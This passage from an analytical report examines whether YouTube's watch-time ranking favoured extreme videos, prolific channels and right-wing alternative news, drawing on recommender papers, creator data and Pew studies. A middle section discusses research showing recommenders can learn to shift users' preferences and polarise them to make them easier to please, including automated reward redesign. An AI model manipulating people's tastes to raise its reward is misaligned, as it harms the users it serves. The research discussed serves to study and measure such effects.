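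How much this changed the results depends on the weights in the formula, which YouTube doesn't publish. A ranker that weighted watch time nine times as heavily as likes would have more than one objective but still behave much like the old one. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, Beaupré, a director at the company, says YouTube now aims for long-term value to the user and that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value".

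The newest systems use language models. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), which Goodrow co-wrote, adapts Google's Gemini to generate candidates. It gives each video a short code derived from its content, so that similar videos have similar codes, and trains the model on viewing histories, titles, descriptions and captions. The model then generates the codes of videos the viewer might watch next, much as a chatbot generates words. Unlike the 2016 network, which could ignore what people said in a video, this model has the transcript. That might make it easier to distinguish a historian's video about Nazis from a history video made by a Nazi, although the published training objective doesn't require the model to do so.

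For long videos, people clicked PLUM's recommendations 1.42 times as often as the previous model's, but each view lasted 0.72 times as long. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.02, so watch time per impression, which the 2016 ranker predicted, hardly changed. PLUM also recommended a wider range of long videos, with 2.6 times as many needed to account for 95 percent of impressions. This should benefit niche videos of every kind, including some political ones.

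A related system summarises each viewer's interests for use by YouTube's other models. Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *TokenMinds* that it had been running on all of YouTube's traffic for more than nine months. They trained it to predict a sample of the videos a person would watch over the next 24 hours, which they found worked better than predicting only the next one. The sampling favours videos that score well on a combination of satisfaction signals.

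YouTube's engineers have also tried to make the recommender less repetitive. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction, now in use at YouTube, for models that overrate the creators and genres a viewer already knows. In live tests it moved viewing towards unfamiliar material, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly. A bias towards the familiar would tend to keep the audience of a talk show watching talk shows. That may be monotonous, but it counts against the idea that the recommender always pushes people towards more extreme videos.

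### Whether extreme material holds attention longer

None of the published objectives contains a term for how extreme a video is, so if a ranker trained on watch time favours extremes, the cause has to be in how people watch.

The simplest argument that training on watch time favours extremes is that shocking or enraging videos hold attention better than sober ones, so a ranker that predicts watch time will put them first. Brittan Heller, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center, told Bloomberg that people on the political fringes knew that "the more outrageous the content is, the more views". According to the same investigation in the Daily Herald, an employee grouped alt-right videos into a hypothetical YouTube category around early 2018, and it ranked alongside music, sports and gaming by engagement.

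That result shows a large audience, but a category's total engagement depends on how many videos it contains and how broadly the employee defined it. The result doesn't show that someone offered an alt-right video would watch for longer than someone offered a football match, which is the comparison the ranker makes.

YouTube replies that it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, and that many viewers find it off-putting. It points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round, though uploaders make many more flat-earth videos. This is a weak comparison, since few people make a video arguing that the Earth is round unless they already have an audience for science. The company's experience with tabloid material is more informative. In 2015 it noticed sensationalist videos appearing on homepages and took steps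 to demote them. When it did, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months compared with leaving such material alone.

This supports YouTube's claim that sensational material reduces watch time in the long run. It also means that the recommender had been putting such videos on people's homepages while YouTube was ranking by watch time. Perhaps the videos did well each time someone saw them but made people less keen to come back. If so, a recommender optimised only for the next video would promote them, and one optimised for viewing over the next ten weeks would not. YouTube hasn't published the experiment in enough detail to check this, and videos about celebrity scandals are poor evidence of how people respond to a white nationalist's lecture.

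Ranking by watch time should at least have held back videos that people quickly abandon because the content is misleading or repellent. It does not hold back videos that make viewers furious but keep them watching, because an angry viewer's minutes count as much as an admirer's.

The more serious weakness in YouTube's reply is that it relies on averages, while the recommender predicts what a particular viewer will do. Imagine that YouTube shows a conspiracy documentary to 1,000 people, and two of them watch it for 40 minutes each. That comes to 4.8 seconds per impression, so the documentary would rank below a comedy clip that averages 12 seconds. But suppose both viewers belong to a group of 20 people with similar histories, whom the network can distinguish from everyone else. Within that group the documentary averages 240 seconds. The recommender would show the comedy clip to the other 980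 people and the documentary to these 20, including the 18 who hadn't shown any interest in it.

So the documentary can be unpopular with most viewers, as YouTube says, and still be the best choice for a few. Whether this is a rabbit hole depends on what the 20 people were already watching. If they share a taste for similar documentaries, the recommender is serving an existing interest. If they share only a talk show, the recommender could be introducing some of them to something new, and premise 4 would be true for them even though the average viewer never sees the documentary.

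### Whether a recommender gains by changing tastes

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that software rewarded for clicks can get more reward by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, as well as by finding what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The software can learn to change people in this way through trial and error, even if no engineer intends it and the software has no concept of a person, provided that its training gives early recommendations credit for what people do later.

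Suppose a viewer would watch a football video for ten minutes tonight and another for ten minutes tomorrow. If shown a conspiracy documentary instead, the viewer would watch only six minutes tonight, but would acquire a taste for the genre and watch twenty minutes tomorrow. A recommender that ranks videos by predicted watch time tonight chooses football. A recommender that also counts tomorrow's minutes at 90 percent of their value gets $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$ from football and $6 + 0.9 \times 20 = 24$ from the documentary, so it chooses the documentary. It would do so at any weight above 40 percent.

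The calculation would give the same result if the second video were about chess. Russell's argument that changing people's tastes leads to extremism also depends on his premise about predictability, which applies better to a recommender trained on clicks than to one trained on watch time. A recommender can easily predict what a viewer with one fixed obsession will click on, but if that viewer watches for only five minutes a day, the prediction adds very little watch time. For a recommender trained on watch time, Russell would need to show that people with extreme tastes watch more, or that they are easier to keep watching.

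The ranker in the 2016 paper predicts the watch time of one impression, and the candidate network predicts one next video. Neither training objective accounts for what the viewer wants next month, so the football video ranks higher. YouTube published its work on reinforcement learning about two years after reaching its target. The later systems predict further ahead, but not very far. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranker on YouTube's watch page as estimating long-term value from rewards collected within a session.

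This reply is strong but has a gap, which David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They built a toy environment in which an action that brings a high reward now lowers later rewards. A learner trained only on immediate reward should take that action every time. But when they trained many such learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the learners could end up giving up immediate reward for later gains, because the replacement step favoured learners whose earlier choices had raised their later rewards.

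YouTube's live experiments can also select for recommenders that change viewers' tastes. Suppose one version of the ranker happens to give its test group a lasting taste for longer videos. If the taste develops before the test ends, the group's watch time goes up, and the engineers have a reason to keep that version, even if they never find out why it did better. The 2016 system went through tests of this kind, so the engineers' choices could have led it to change tastes even if it only predicted the next video.

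Google has since automated part of this selection. In the system that Wang and colleagues describe, Gemini models propose changes to the ranker, including to the reward itself, and choose which versions to test on live traffic. They evaluate the results using measures of long-term satisfaction that can take days or weeks to collect. One reward that the models designed raised YouTube's site-wide metric by 0.05 percent. According to the paper, the system runs around 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. More experiments create more chances of picking a version that raises the metric by changing viewers' tastes. The system could also reject such versions if YouTube measured shifts in taste and included them in the limits it already places on the models.

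Selection of this kind probably had little effect on politics between 2012 and 2016. Live tests are usually short, tastes change slowly, and political videos made up only part of what people watched. A version of the recommender that made a few thousand viewers more extreme would barely change the site's total watch time. Changes that affected everyone, such as better suggestions for music, would have had much more influence on which version won.

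Simulations give the argument limited support. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), trained a recommender on simulated news readers whose political leanings could shift in response to what they saw. The recommender consistently learned to polarise readers with its early choices, then got clicks more reliably by catering to their polarised views. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find such a strategy when one exists. But the researchers wrote the rules by which the readers became polarised, and real viewers may be harder to polarise or may get bored. The simulation also did not model the reward, time horizon or competing videos that YouTube's recommender worked with.

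Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest how a company might check its own system. They also used simulated users, and found that a recommender trained for long-run engagement shifted preferences in ways that made the users easier to please. They then trained a separate model on past interactions to estimate how a new recommender would shift preferences before its release, and penalised shifts that went too far from a chosen baseline. The penalised recommender still kept its simulated users engaged. Applying the method to YouTube would require long viewing histories and records of what the recommender had offered each person, and someone would have to decide which changes of taste count as harmless. Goodrow regards some change as the point of the product. He said on the *Cristos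 Goodrow* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that people's interests change over the years and that YouTube has to grow with them.

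## Whether watch time favoured channels that published a great deal

The 2016 ranker predicts how long a person will watch a video, and its objective doesn't depend on how much the video's channel publishes. Premise 2, that ranking by watch time favoured high-volume channels, therefore needs an explanation of how volume could have helped. Long videos could have helped because a video that someone watches for forty minutes adds more watch time than one that ends after four. The benefit of frequent uploading is harder to attribute to watch-time ranking, because although it probably did help channels, it seems to have helped them before March 2012 as well, when YouTube still ranked by views.

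### Uploads, length and catalogue

A channel can publish a great deal by uploading often, making long videos, or building up a large catalogue. A channel that posts four minutes of video every day publishes as many hours as one that posts a two-hour lecture once a month, but the daily channel adds thirty new videos a month that YouTube can recommend, while the lecture channel adds one. A channel that stopped uploading years ago may still have more hours in its catalogue than either.

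Take two invented channels. An animator releases one short film a month, and a talk show puts out an episode a day.

| In one month | Animator | Talk show |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1 | 30 |
| Views per upload | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Minutes watched per view | 2.5 | 20 |
| Total views | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Total watch time | about 41,700 hours | 500,000 hours |
| Watch time per upload | about 41,700 hours | about 16,700 hours |

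The talk show has 30 times as many uploads as the animator and a twentieth of the views on each, so it has one and a half times the animator's total views. People watch for 8 times as many minutes per view, so it has 12 times the hours ($30 \times \tfrac{1}{20} \times 8 = 12$). If YouTube had given out recommendations according to each channel's total, the switch from views to watch time would have raised the talk show's recommendations from 1.5 times the animator's to 12 times.

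But the ranker scores individual videos by watch time per impression, so an episode could rank above the animator's film even though the film collects two and a half times as many hours as any one episode. If 5 percent of people shown each video click on it, the film averages 7.5 seconds per impression and the episode 60. The film would need clicks from 40 percent to match the episode.

Long episodes help the talk show directly, provided that people keep watching, which was the point of YouTube's 2012 warning against padding. The company's current advice is more favourable to short videos. YouTube says that it uses both the minutes and the percentage of a video watched, and that the percentage matters more for short videos.

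### How frequent uploads could help

More uploads give the recommender more videos to choose from. In an undated post about its Creator Playbook, a guide for video makers, YouTube wrote that uploading frequently "will help YouTube surface your videos to more potential viewers". It described one video a week as typical of successful channels. It also suggested filming behind the scenes or answering comments on camera to get more videos from the same production work.

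Suppose each upload has a 5 percent chance of catching on, independently of the others. A channel with one upload a month then has a 5 percent chance of a success that month, while a channel with thirty has a 79 percent chance of at least one. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, because someone bored by Monday's episode is less likely to click on Tuesday's, and the episodes compete for the same viewers' time. But YouTube sets no limit on how many of a channel's videos it can recommend to one person in a day, according to Social Media Today.

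YouTube has contradicted itself about whether its algorithms reward channels for uploading more videos. Rachel Alves, who works on the recommender, says in Adgully's *YouTube Answers Common Questions About its Recommendation Algorithms* that they don't optimise for the number of videos a channel uploads and never have. Yet in version 1.5 of its Playbook, YouTube promised that "More content will lead to more viewership and better ranking in algorithms". Matt Gielen, who ran programming for the animation network Frederator, quotes the line in Tubefilter's *WTF Is Watch Time?!* (2016). The Playbook line may have been a careless way of saying that channels with more videos have more chances to be recommended, even if the algorithms don't favour them for uploading more.

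The promise in version 1.5 of the Playbook probably predates the switch to watch time, since Tubefilter's *Highlights From The Latest YouTube Creator Playbook* (2012) reports that YouTube released an updated Playbook in February 2012. *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?* (Ribes, 2020) notes that the "reply girls" of that period uploaded an average of five videos a day. Both suggest that frequent uploading already helped channels when YouTube ranked by views.

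Channels that publish often also benefit from freshness, which the 2016 system took into account through its "example age" input. Pew Research Center followed the videos that popular channels posted in the first week of 2019 and found that 64 percent of the views they received in their first seven days came on the day of posting. A daily show always has a video less than a day old, whereas a monthly one has such a video on one day in thirty. Some of that first-day viewing must come from subscribers who would have watched without a recommendation. The figure also exaggerates how quickly viewing falls off, because Pew didn't count later views.

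Recommendations based on viewing histories probably help channels with series. The candidate network learned which videos people watch after which others, and episode 13 of a video-game series following episode 12 is one of the easiest sequences to learn. YouTube also tells channel owners that a new episode can send viewers back to older ones, and that newcomers sometimes binge-watch a channel's old videos. After a year, the invented animator has only half an hour of film for a newcomer to watch, while the talk show has 365 episodes.

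The last possibility is that YouTube gave a video credit for what people watched next. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, quotes an example from YouTube's training material for creators. A six-minute video that people watched for 3.3 minutes, in visits that averaged 20 minutes, would beat a three-minute video that they watched to the end in visits that averaged 10. A channel with a large catalogue can fill more of the visit with its own videos, but it should get the same credit if people go on to other channels. This explanation has the least support for the later years of the target, since the 2016 ranker wasn't trained to give such credit.

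### What happened to animation

Cartoon Brew got the example in the training material from Ross O'Donovan, an Australian animator known online as Rubber Ninja. In 2014 he posted a nine-minute video arguing that YouTube now rewarded minutes watched and frequent uploads, and that channels that excelled at both got better placement and better-paying advertisers. Animators could not supply the minutes or the frequent uploads. Simon's Cat, one of the most successful independent animation channels, had uploaded about 70 minutes of video in six years. Game Grumps, a video-game show on which O'Donovan also appeared, produced 30 minutes a day and would have matched that total in less than three days.

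The training material supports what O'Donovan said about minutes, though it doesn't mention frequent uploads. His point about labour holds even if YouTube never counted uploads. If twenty minutes of conversation takes an afternoon to make and twenty minutes of animation takes months, a ranking that gives those minutes equal weight favours conversation.

To look for signs that animators had adapted, Ribes collected data on 3,376 videos that 25 animation channels published between 2006 and 2018. The average length rose from 45 seconds in 2010 to 3 minutes in 2012 and almost 10 minutes in 2018. The channels published 28 videos in 2011, 229 in 2012 and 768 in 2018. Multiplying the number of videos by their average length gives about 11 hours of video in 2012 and 128 in 2018, though more channels were active by then.

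The channels managed this partly by animating less. They simplified their characters, used flat colours and left backgrounds nearly empty. Some filmed themselves drawing, answered viewers' questions or reviewed products. Others turned to machinima, which is animation made inside a video game. One Minecraft channel published two or three such videos a day, while another channel in the sample released a 3D animation about once every three months.

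The increase in length fits O'Donovan's account, but things other than the ranking could have caused it. From 2014, YouTube paid advertising income only on videos longer than a minute, and the share of shorter videos in the sample fell from 13 percent that year to 3 percent in 2018. The jump in output between 2011 and 2012 is even weaker evidence, because the number of channels in the sample rose from three to seven. Ribes also chose his channels from a February 2019 ranking of popular ones, which would exclude animators who kept making short films and lost their audience, as well as any who made longer videos and failed anyway.

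Within the sample, publishing more didn't reliably bring more views. Gaming videos made up 21 percent of the total and received about 9 percent of the views, while comedy made up 25 percent and received 49 percent. Older videos had more time to collect views, and a count of views can understate a long gaming video's watch time. Still, these proportions are evidence against the idea that output mattered most.

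Gielen had access to the private statistics of Frederator's channels. In Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2016), he and his colleague Jeremy Rosen report that on the network's main channel, videos that people watched for more than eight minutes on average drew over 350 percent more views in their first month than those watched for under five. However, few videos averaged more than eight minutes of viewing, and people also watch videos they like for longer, so a video's quality could explain both its longer watch time and its additional views.

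### Daily uploads and breaks

By 2016, according to Gielen, popular gaming channels were uploading several times a day. Frederator's main channel tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its uploads and views rose together between April and July 2015, then both declined. In late October it began posting a lot of promotional videos, which its audience mostly ignored, and views suffered until it stopped in late December. By spring 2016 it was approaching 30 uploads every four weeks and had more views than ever.

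These figures can't isolate the effect of upload frequency because the channel also changed what it uploaded. The promotional videos are the most informative part because they were extra uploads that didn't bring extra viewing.

Daily vloggers, who film their own lives, relied on posting often and kept their videos fairly short. David Dobrik posted almost every day for years, and each of his videos ran for four minutes and twenty seconds. He then took a month off before his 420th video, which drew more than 10 million views. Breaking News' *YouTube product manager addresses concerns over algorithm’s role in creator burnout* (2019) presents his return as support for an analysis by Todd Beaupré, then a product manager at YouTube. Beaupré examined hundreds of channels that took two-week breaks and concluded that the effect of a break depended on the audience. Vloggers had more trouble taking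 time off because their viewers expected constant output.

Dobrik could take a month off because he already had millions of fans. Elle Mills, who had become the public face of creator burnout, told Beaupré that a growing channel needs to appear every week to build trust, and that its owner can be "a little looser" about the schedule only after that. Her best-known break lasted just a few weeks. Tubefilter (2025) reports that most of the creators who took breaks in that period admitted to being burnt out after years of steady production.

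YouTube now tells creators that it has studied thousands of channels that took a break and found no correlation between the length of the break and the change in views. This doesn't rule out losses from taking a break. If every channel lost a tenth of its audience, however long its break lasted, the correlation would still be zero. The company also says that growth in views "across uploads" is unrelated to the time between them. If that refers to views per upload, a channel that uploads twice as often still gets twice as many views in total. In the same guidance, YouTube lists "Uploading less frequently than usual" among the common reasons why a channel loses traffic from recommendations.

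Companies that sell services to creators report worse results for channels that pause or upload rarely. AIR Media-Tech's *How many videos per week on YouTube* reports that channels that stopped uploading for two weeks or more at least three times a year got fewer views per video than channels that kept to their usual schedule. In vidIQ's *How Often to Post on YouTube?*, median monthly growth in views was 0.53 percent for channels with less than one upload a month and 0.89 percent for those with one to three. Neither comparison rules out the possibility that creators upload less because their audience is shrinking.

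The journalist Mark Bergen, who wrote a history of YouTube, heard the same belief from creators. In Fresh Air's *How YouTube became one of the planet's most influential media businesses*, he says that nobody at the company ordered them to publish every day, but the most successful ones studied their figures and could see that people with a more regular output "tend to get a better chance of being distributed". Bergen is reporting a pattern that creators noticed, so the doubt about cause and effect applies here too. Even if they were mistaken, their belief gave them a reason to upload more.

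The evidence supports a modest version of premise 2. Long videos that kept their audience almost certainly gained from the switch to watch time. Frequent uploads probably brought more recommendations in total, but there is little sign that the switch increased this advantage. Uploads that nobody wanted to watch seem to have brought no advantage.

### One week on popular channels

By the beginning of 2019, a small group of prolific channels produced most of what popular channels published. Pew Research Center's *A Week in the Life of Popular YouTube Channels* covers the 43,770 channels Pew identified with at least 250,000 subscribers. In seven days, these channels posted 243,254 videos totalling 48,486 hours.

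Only 56 percent of the channels posted anything that week. Among those that did, 14 percent posted ten or more videos and accounted for 75 percent of all uploads. They averaged about 53 videos each, compared with about three for the other active channels. News and sports dominated the lists of the most prolific channels, and channels that posted anything about American politics or current events averaged 63 videos. Many of these were probably broadcasters posting clips from their programmes rather than lone commentators.

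Publishing many videos did not guarantee a large audience. Half the videos got fewer than 3,860 views in their first week, even though every channel had at least 250,000 subscribers, and the top tenth of videos received 79 percent of the views. Gaming was among the most viewed genres despite its abundance, accounting for 18 percent of the English-language videos. Gaming videos were also much longer than most.

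Pew did not publish the share of views that went to the most prolific channels, and it counted views instead of hours. It also had no comparable count from before 2012. Television stations and gamers would publish a lot under almost any ranking system, so the concentration of uploads in 2019 is not enough to show that watch time caused it.

### The watch-hour threshold for advertising income

YouTube's payment rules reward watch time more explicitly. From April 2017, a channel needed 10,000 lifetime views to share in advertising income. In January 2018, YouTube replaced this threshold with 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of watch time within twelve months, and applied the new rule to existing channels on February 20 (YouTube, 2018). The old threshold counted views regardless of video length, so the eligibility rules have favoured long videos only since 2018.

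The company said it wanted to keep out spammers and impersonators after a difficult year with advertisers, and that 99 percent of the channels affected had earned less than $100 in the previous year. The rule hardly mattered for established channels, since even the invented animator collects ten times the required hours in a single month. YouTube introduced it fifteen months after reaching a billion hours a day, so it can't explain what creators did while the company was pursuing that target.

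YouTube announced in August 2026 that the requirement will double to 8,000 hours on February 1, 2027, and that the alternative for Shorts will double to 20 million views in 90 days. RedShark News' *YouTube changes unsettle creators as now it changes how views are counted* cites an estimate by the data company CreatorDB that about 85,000 channels meet the old threshold but not the new one. That is roughly one in eight of the channels that meet the old threshold.

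From the same date, channels will stay active in the program if they publish two long videos or five Shorts every 90 days, or if they get 1,000 watch hours in a year, according to The Next Web's *YouTube just doubled the price of admission to its Partner Program*. A channel with a popular catalogue could therefore keep earning from old videos without uploading anything.

### Children's videos and AI-generated channels

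One children's channel that worked with Frederator gained viewers by publishing less. It had been uploading three or four videos a week, running 3, 10, 30 and 70 minutes. The 70-minute videos drew far more views in their first two days, although they were mostly recycled material. On Gielen and Rosen's advice, the channel dropped everything else and posted one 70-minute video a week. Over the next six weeks it uploaded 75 percent fewer videos, and its average daily views rose by 500,000.

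This is weaker evidence for length than it looks, because people watched the 70-minute videos for the same average time as the channel's shorter ones. The longer videos earned no more watch time per view, so a ranker that predicted watch time per impression would have ranked them higher only if more people clicked. Perhaps parents chose them to avoid having to come back to the screen. Gielen and Rosen offer the case as an anecdote, and six weeks on one channel can't settle whether watch time favoured longer videos.

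Children's videos also weaken the argument that watch time measures satisfaction, because it assumes that dissatisfied viewers leave. A toddler may not know how to stop a video, and a busy parent may not be watching. Pew found that videos made for children were a small share of the English-language total but were longer and got more views than videos for general audiences. Their popularity may reflect what children enjoy, what parents find convenient, or how long a video plays before anyone turns it off.

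AI-generated channels, which spread in 2025 and 2026, avoid the constraint that O'Donovan complained about, since software can produce animation faster than a talk show can record conversation. A ranker trained on watch time would still show their videos only to people likely to watch them, so volume alone would not make these channels the biggest winners. But an operator who can make a thousand videos cheaply can find out which ten hold people's attention and make a thousand more like those.

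A channel can also reach a payment threshold by publishing many weak videos. An operator who uploaded 1,000 generated videos in a year, each with 300 one-minute views, would collect 5,000 hours of watch time, enough for the threshold that YouTube introduced partly to exclude spammers. To reach 8,000 hours, the operator would need another 600 videos, which may take only a few days to make. YouTube could still turn the channel down, because it said in 2018 that size alone doesn't make a channel suitable for advertising. The operator also couldn't qualify this way with Shorts, because YouTube doesn't count time spent in the Shorts feed towards the required hours.

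Outsiders will find it harder to tell how many people really watch high-volume channels. From August 24, 2026, YouTube counts a view as soon as the first frame plays, although it still bases payments on stricter measures. A channel with thousands of uploads can now display a huge number of views even if most people left within a second. RedShark News doesn't expect the change to make it easier to tell good videos from "AI slop".

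## Alternative news channels on YouTube and who watched them

Political talk seems well suited to a ranking that rewards watch time, because it is cheap to record, it can run for hours, and some viewers will stay for most of it. Premise 3 is that alternative news channels were among the gainers, and views of the best-documented group, on the political right, did rise during the years of the billion-hour target. But YouTube as a whole was also growing quickly, and whether alternative news gained depends partly on which channels a researcher counts as alternative.

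### Who counts as alternative

In the Pew Research Center report *Many Americans Get News on YouTube, Where News Organizations and Independent Producers*, Stocking, van Kessel and colleagues (2020) sorted news channels by who runs them. They started with 145 known channels, followed YouTube's recommendations to more than 17,000 others, and kept the 377 that had at least 100,000 subscribers and mostly covered news. News organisations ran 49 percent of these, 42 percent were independent, and the rest belonged to bodies such as advocacy groups and government agencies. The search may have missed channels that YouTube seldom recommended.

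The "independent" category extends well beyond the political fringe and includes Philip DeFranco's news show and the left-wing commentary channel Secular Talk. Pew's researchers watched nearly 3,000 videos that the 100 most viewed news channels posted in December 2019, looking for certain conspiracy theories, including QAnon, which concerns a supposed "deep state". At least one of these theories was mentioned, though not necessarily endorsed, in 21 percent of the independents' videos and 2 percent of the news organisations' videos. Fourteen percent of the independents' videos were mainly about one of the theories.

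In *Alternative Influence* (2018), Rebecca Lewis defined a narrower category based on who appears with whom. She looked up the guests on a political channel, visited the guests' own channels, and noted whom they hosted in turn. This led her to about 65 people on 81 channels, each with between 10,000 and 2.5 million subscribers. This Alternative Influence Network ranges from the conservative Ben Shapiro to Richard Spencer, the white nationalist who popularised the term "alt-right". Lewis argues that its members are united by a "reactionary" opposition to feminism, social justice and left-wing politics.

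International Policy Digest's *The Right Wing vs. the Left Wing on YouTube* objects that Lewis puts mainstream conservatives and white supremacists under one label although their views may differ fundamentally. Lewis counts a debate as a connection, so opponents can end up in the same network. Her list includes Steven Bonnell (Destiny), a left-leaning streamer who often debates the right. The article also points out that a short path connects almost any two people in a highly connected network, so finding one from Dave Rubin, a talk-show host who calls himself a classical liberal, to a white nationalist means little.

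Lewis argues that a guest gains from an appearance even if the host disagrees, because hosts with mainstream audiences "lend their credibility" to extremists by talking to them on friendly terms. Her main example is Rubin's 2017 interview with Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk-show host who promotes scientific racism. Molyneux said that black and white men's brains differ in size, and Rubin did not challenge him. Rubin then posted links from Molyneux's team under the video. Lewis said in The Daily Beast's *Inside YouTube’s Far-Right Radicalization Factory* that an interview like this "gives a generally unchallenged platform" to such ideas. She told Vice that she saw hosts like Rubin and Joe Rogan, the comedian and podcaster, as the main point of entry.

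She also replies to the point about debates by noting that Carl Benjamin, a British YouTuber who attacks feminism, argued against Spencer in a debate on race in January 2018 but had also been a friendly guest of the white nationalist Colin Robertson. Benjamin had told Robertson that they had "the same enemies".

These are good reasons to study hosts and guests together, but not to add up their audiences. Most of the network's views came from fans of people like Rogan, who endorsed Bernie Sanders in 2020, so the total doesn't measure the far right's audience. Lewis's method also guaranteed some of the density she found, because she added channels to her list only through guest appearances. She had little evidence of what viewers did after watching. She quotes one commenter who had never heard of Molyneux, watched the whole interview and planned to subscribe to his channel, but she acknowledges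 that finding out how often this happens would take more research.

In *Right-Wing YouTube*, the political scientists Munger and Phillips (2022) dealt with part of the problem by splitting the list. They set aside Rogan, Rubin and others who didn't fit on the right, and sorted the remaining 35 channels into three groups. Their Conservatives, such as Shapiro and Steven Crowder, avoid explicit racism and oppose antisemitism. The Alt-Right channels are openly white nationalist and antisemitic. The Alt-Lite falls between these two groups. Its creators enjoy offending progressives and use more explicit racial rhetoric than the Conservatives, but are rarely openly antisemitic.

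Munger and Phillips put Molyneux in the Alt-Lite, but note that his messaging is more white nationalist than that of others in the group. They accept that the border between the Alt-Lite and the Alt-Right is fuzzy. A viewer who goes from Shapiro to Molyneux therefore moves between two of their categories but stays inside Lewis's network. Another researcher might say that the viewer has reached an extreme channel.

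### Why political talk suits high output

Munger and Phillips point out that an hour of political video can take exactly one hour to make. Some hosts employ editors and others stream from home, whereas a television programme needs camera operators, writers and producers. A second person makes the job easier, because a conversation needs less preparation and editing than a monologue. Hosts can turn their friendships and feuds into a running story, and the news gives them a fresh subject every day.

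The debate between Benjamin and Spencer ran for more than four and a half hours. It was briefly the most popular live video on YouTube, with over 10,000 people watching at once, and the recording later drew another 475,000 views. If 10,000 people had watched throughout, the broadcast would have produced 45,000 hours of watch time, about eleven times the yearly threshold for advertising income that YouTube introduced that month.

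Molyneux's show, Freedomain Radio, takes calls, so listeners supply some of the material. Tim Pool, a former Vice journalist, filmed daily videos in his living room and a weekly podcast around his dining table. Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at the conspiracy outlet Infowars, had passed a million subscribers on his own channel by May 2018. There are similar shows on the left, such as The Young Turks, a daily talk show where Rubin worked before he went independent and moved towards libertarianism.

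Independent channels did not generally publish more than established media. Stocking and colleagues found that in December 2019 the typical news organisation's channel posted 33 videos and the typical independent channel posted 12. The independent channels' videos were longer, at more than 12 minutes compared with about five. Multiplying these figures gives roughly two and three-quarter hours of video that month for the news organisation and two and a half for the independent channel.

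The gap in uploads was even wider in Munger and Phillips's data. The 35 right-wing channels had 26,058 videos, or about 745 each, while the 157 mainstream news channels they used for comparison had 821,840, or more than 5,200 each.

If YouTube had rewarded channels just for uploading often, broadcasters would have gained more than independent commentators, whose advantage was longer videos. So premise 3 fits best with the modest version of premise 2, in which the switch to watch time helped long videos that kept people watching.

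### Growth to 2016 and decline from 2017

Munger and Phillips charted the views of each group's videos from January 2013 to November 2018. In May 2020, they checked how many of the videos were still on YouTube.

| Group | Examples | Views, 2013–16 | Views from mid-2017 | Uploads, 2017–18 | Still online in May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Shapiro, Crowder | Rose | Rose or levelled off | Rose | 99% |
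| Alt-Lite | Molyneux, Watson | Rose | Fell steeply | Rose | 95% |
| Alt-Right | Robertson, Red Ice TV | Rose | Fell steeply | Rose | 90% |

The timing of the growth fits premise 3, but watch time across YouTube rose about 7.5-fold over roughly the same years. Showing that the ranking favoured these channels would require evidence that they grew faster than comparable ones, but the chart covers only right-wing channels.

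In 2017 and 2018 the Alt-Lite and Alt-Right published more but got fewer views, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that more output brings more viewers. YouTube did not begin its announced effort to demote such material until January 2019, so that effort can't have caused the decline in views. Munger and Phillips acknowledge that earlier, unannounced changes to the recommender might have hurt the far right more than other political channels.

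The size of the fall is uncertain. YouTube's public data show only each video's total views to date, so each month's figure is probably the number of views that videos from that month had collected by late 2018. Newer videos had less time to collect views, which would exaggerate a decline. This can't fully explain the fall, though, because views of Conservative videos of the same age did not drop in the same way.

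These channels also accounted for a tiny share of YouTube's watch time. In the first count, no group's videos from any single month had reached 60 million views. Even if each view had lasted 20 minutes, that would have been less than 20 million hours, compared with about 30 billion hours a month for all of YouTube at its target. The company did not need these 35 channels to reach a billion hours a day. But a change too small to affect the site's total could still have greatly helped a channel with a few thousand viewers, without the company noticing.

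Uploads from the 35 channels jumped in January 2013 and again in May 2016, with no matching jumps at the mainstream outlets. The first jump coincided with the likely start of YouTube's four-year plan, but the public did not yet know about the target. Creators could have been responding to the new ranking, which they did know about. But with so few channels, one or two new ones that uploaded often could produce a jump like this.

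By May 2020 the Conservatives had pulled far ahead in views. Crowder's videos had gained about a billion views since the first count, compared with 170 million for Watson's and 150 million for Molyneux's. Munger and Phillips suggest that polished videos on a political issue keep attracting viewers for years, whereas few people want to catch up on an old feud between hosts.

### Low costs and unmet demand

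Munger and Phillips think they can explain the far right's growth without supposing that YouTube changed anyone's mind. Some people already had far-right sympathies, or were close to them, but television offered them little to watch. Video became cheap enough to make that creators could serve this audience, and YouTube made the videos easy to find. At first, the Alt-Lite was the closest match on the site to many conservatives' views. When Shapiro, Crowder and others arrived, many of these viewers switched to them.

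Search results fit this account fairly well. Munger and Phillips looked up the 100 most viewed results for several terms in each month from 2008 to 2018. The right-wing channels almost never appeared for "news" or "economy". But for "feminism", they had up to ten of the top 100 videos in 2016, compared with five for mainstream outlets. In June 2018, Lewis found that all of YouTube's top ten results for "social justice" were criticisms from reactionary channels. These channels seem to have done best on subjects where established media offered little competition, although recommendations may have contributed to their high view counts.

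Munger and Phillips present their account as a hypothesis, and it still allows the recommender a large role, since recommenders are meant to find audiences for niche channels. Suppose someone with white nationalist sympathies would never have heard of Robertson if YouTube hadn't recommended his channel. Robertson gains a viewer because of the recommender, as premise 3 requires, even though the viewer's beliefs stay the same. The hypothesis therefore counts mainly against premise 6, that viewing changed people's beliefs, and much less against premise 3.

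### What YouTube's own staff noticed

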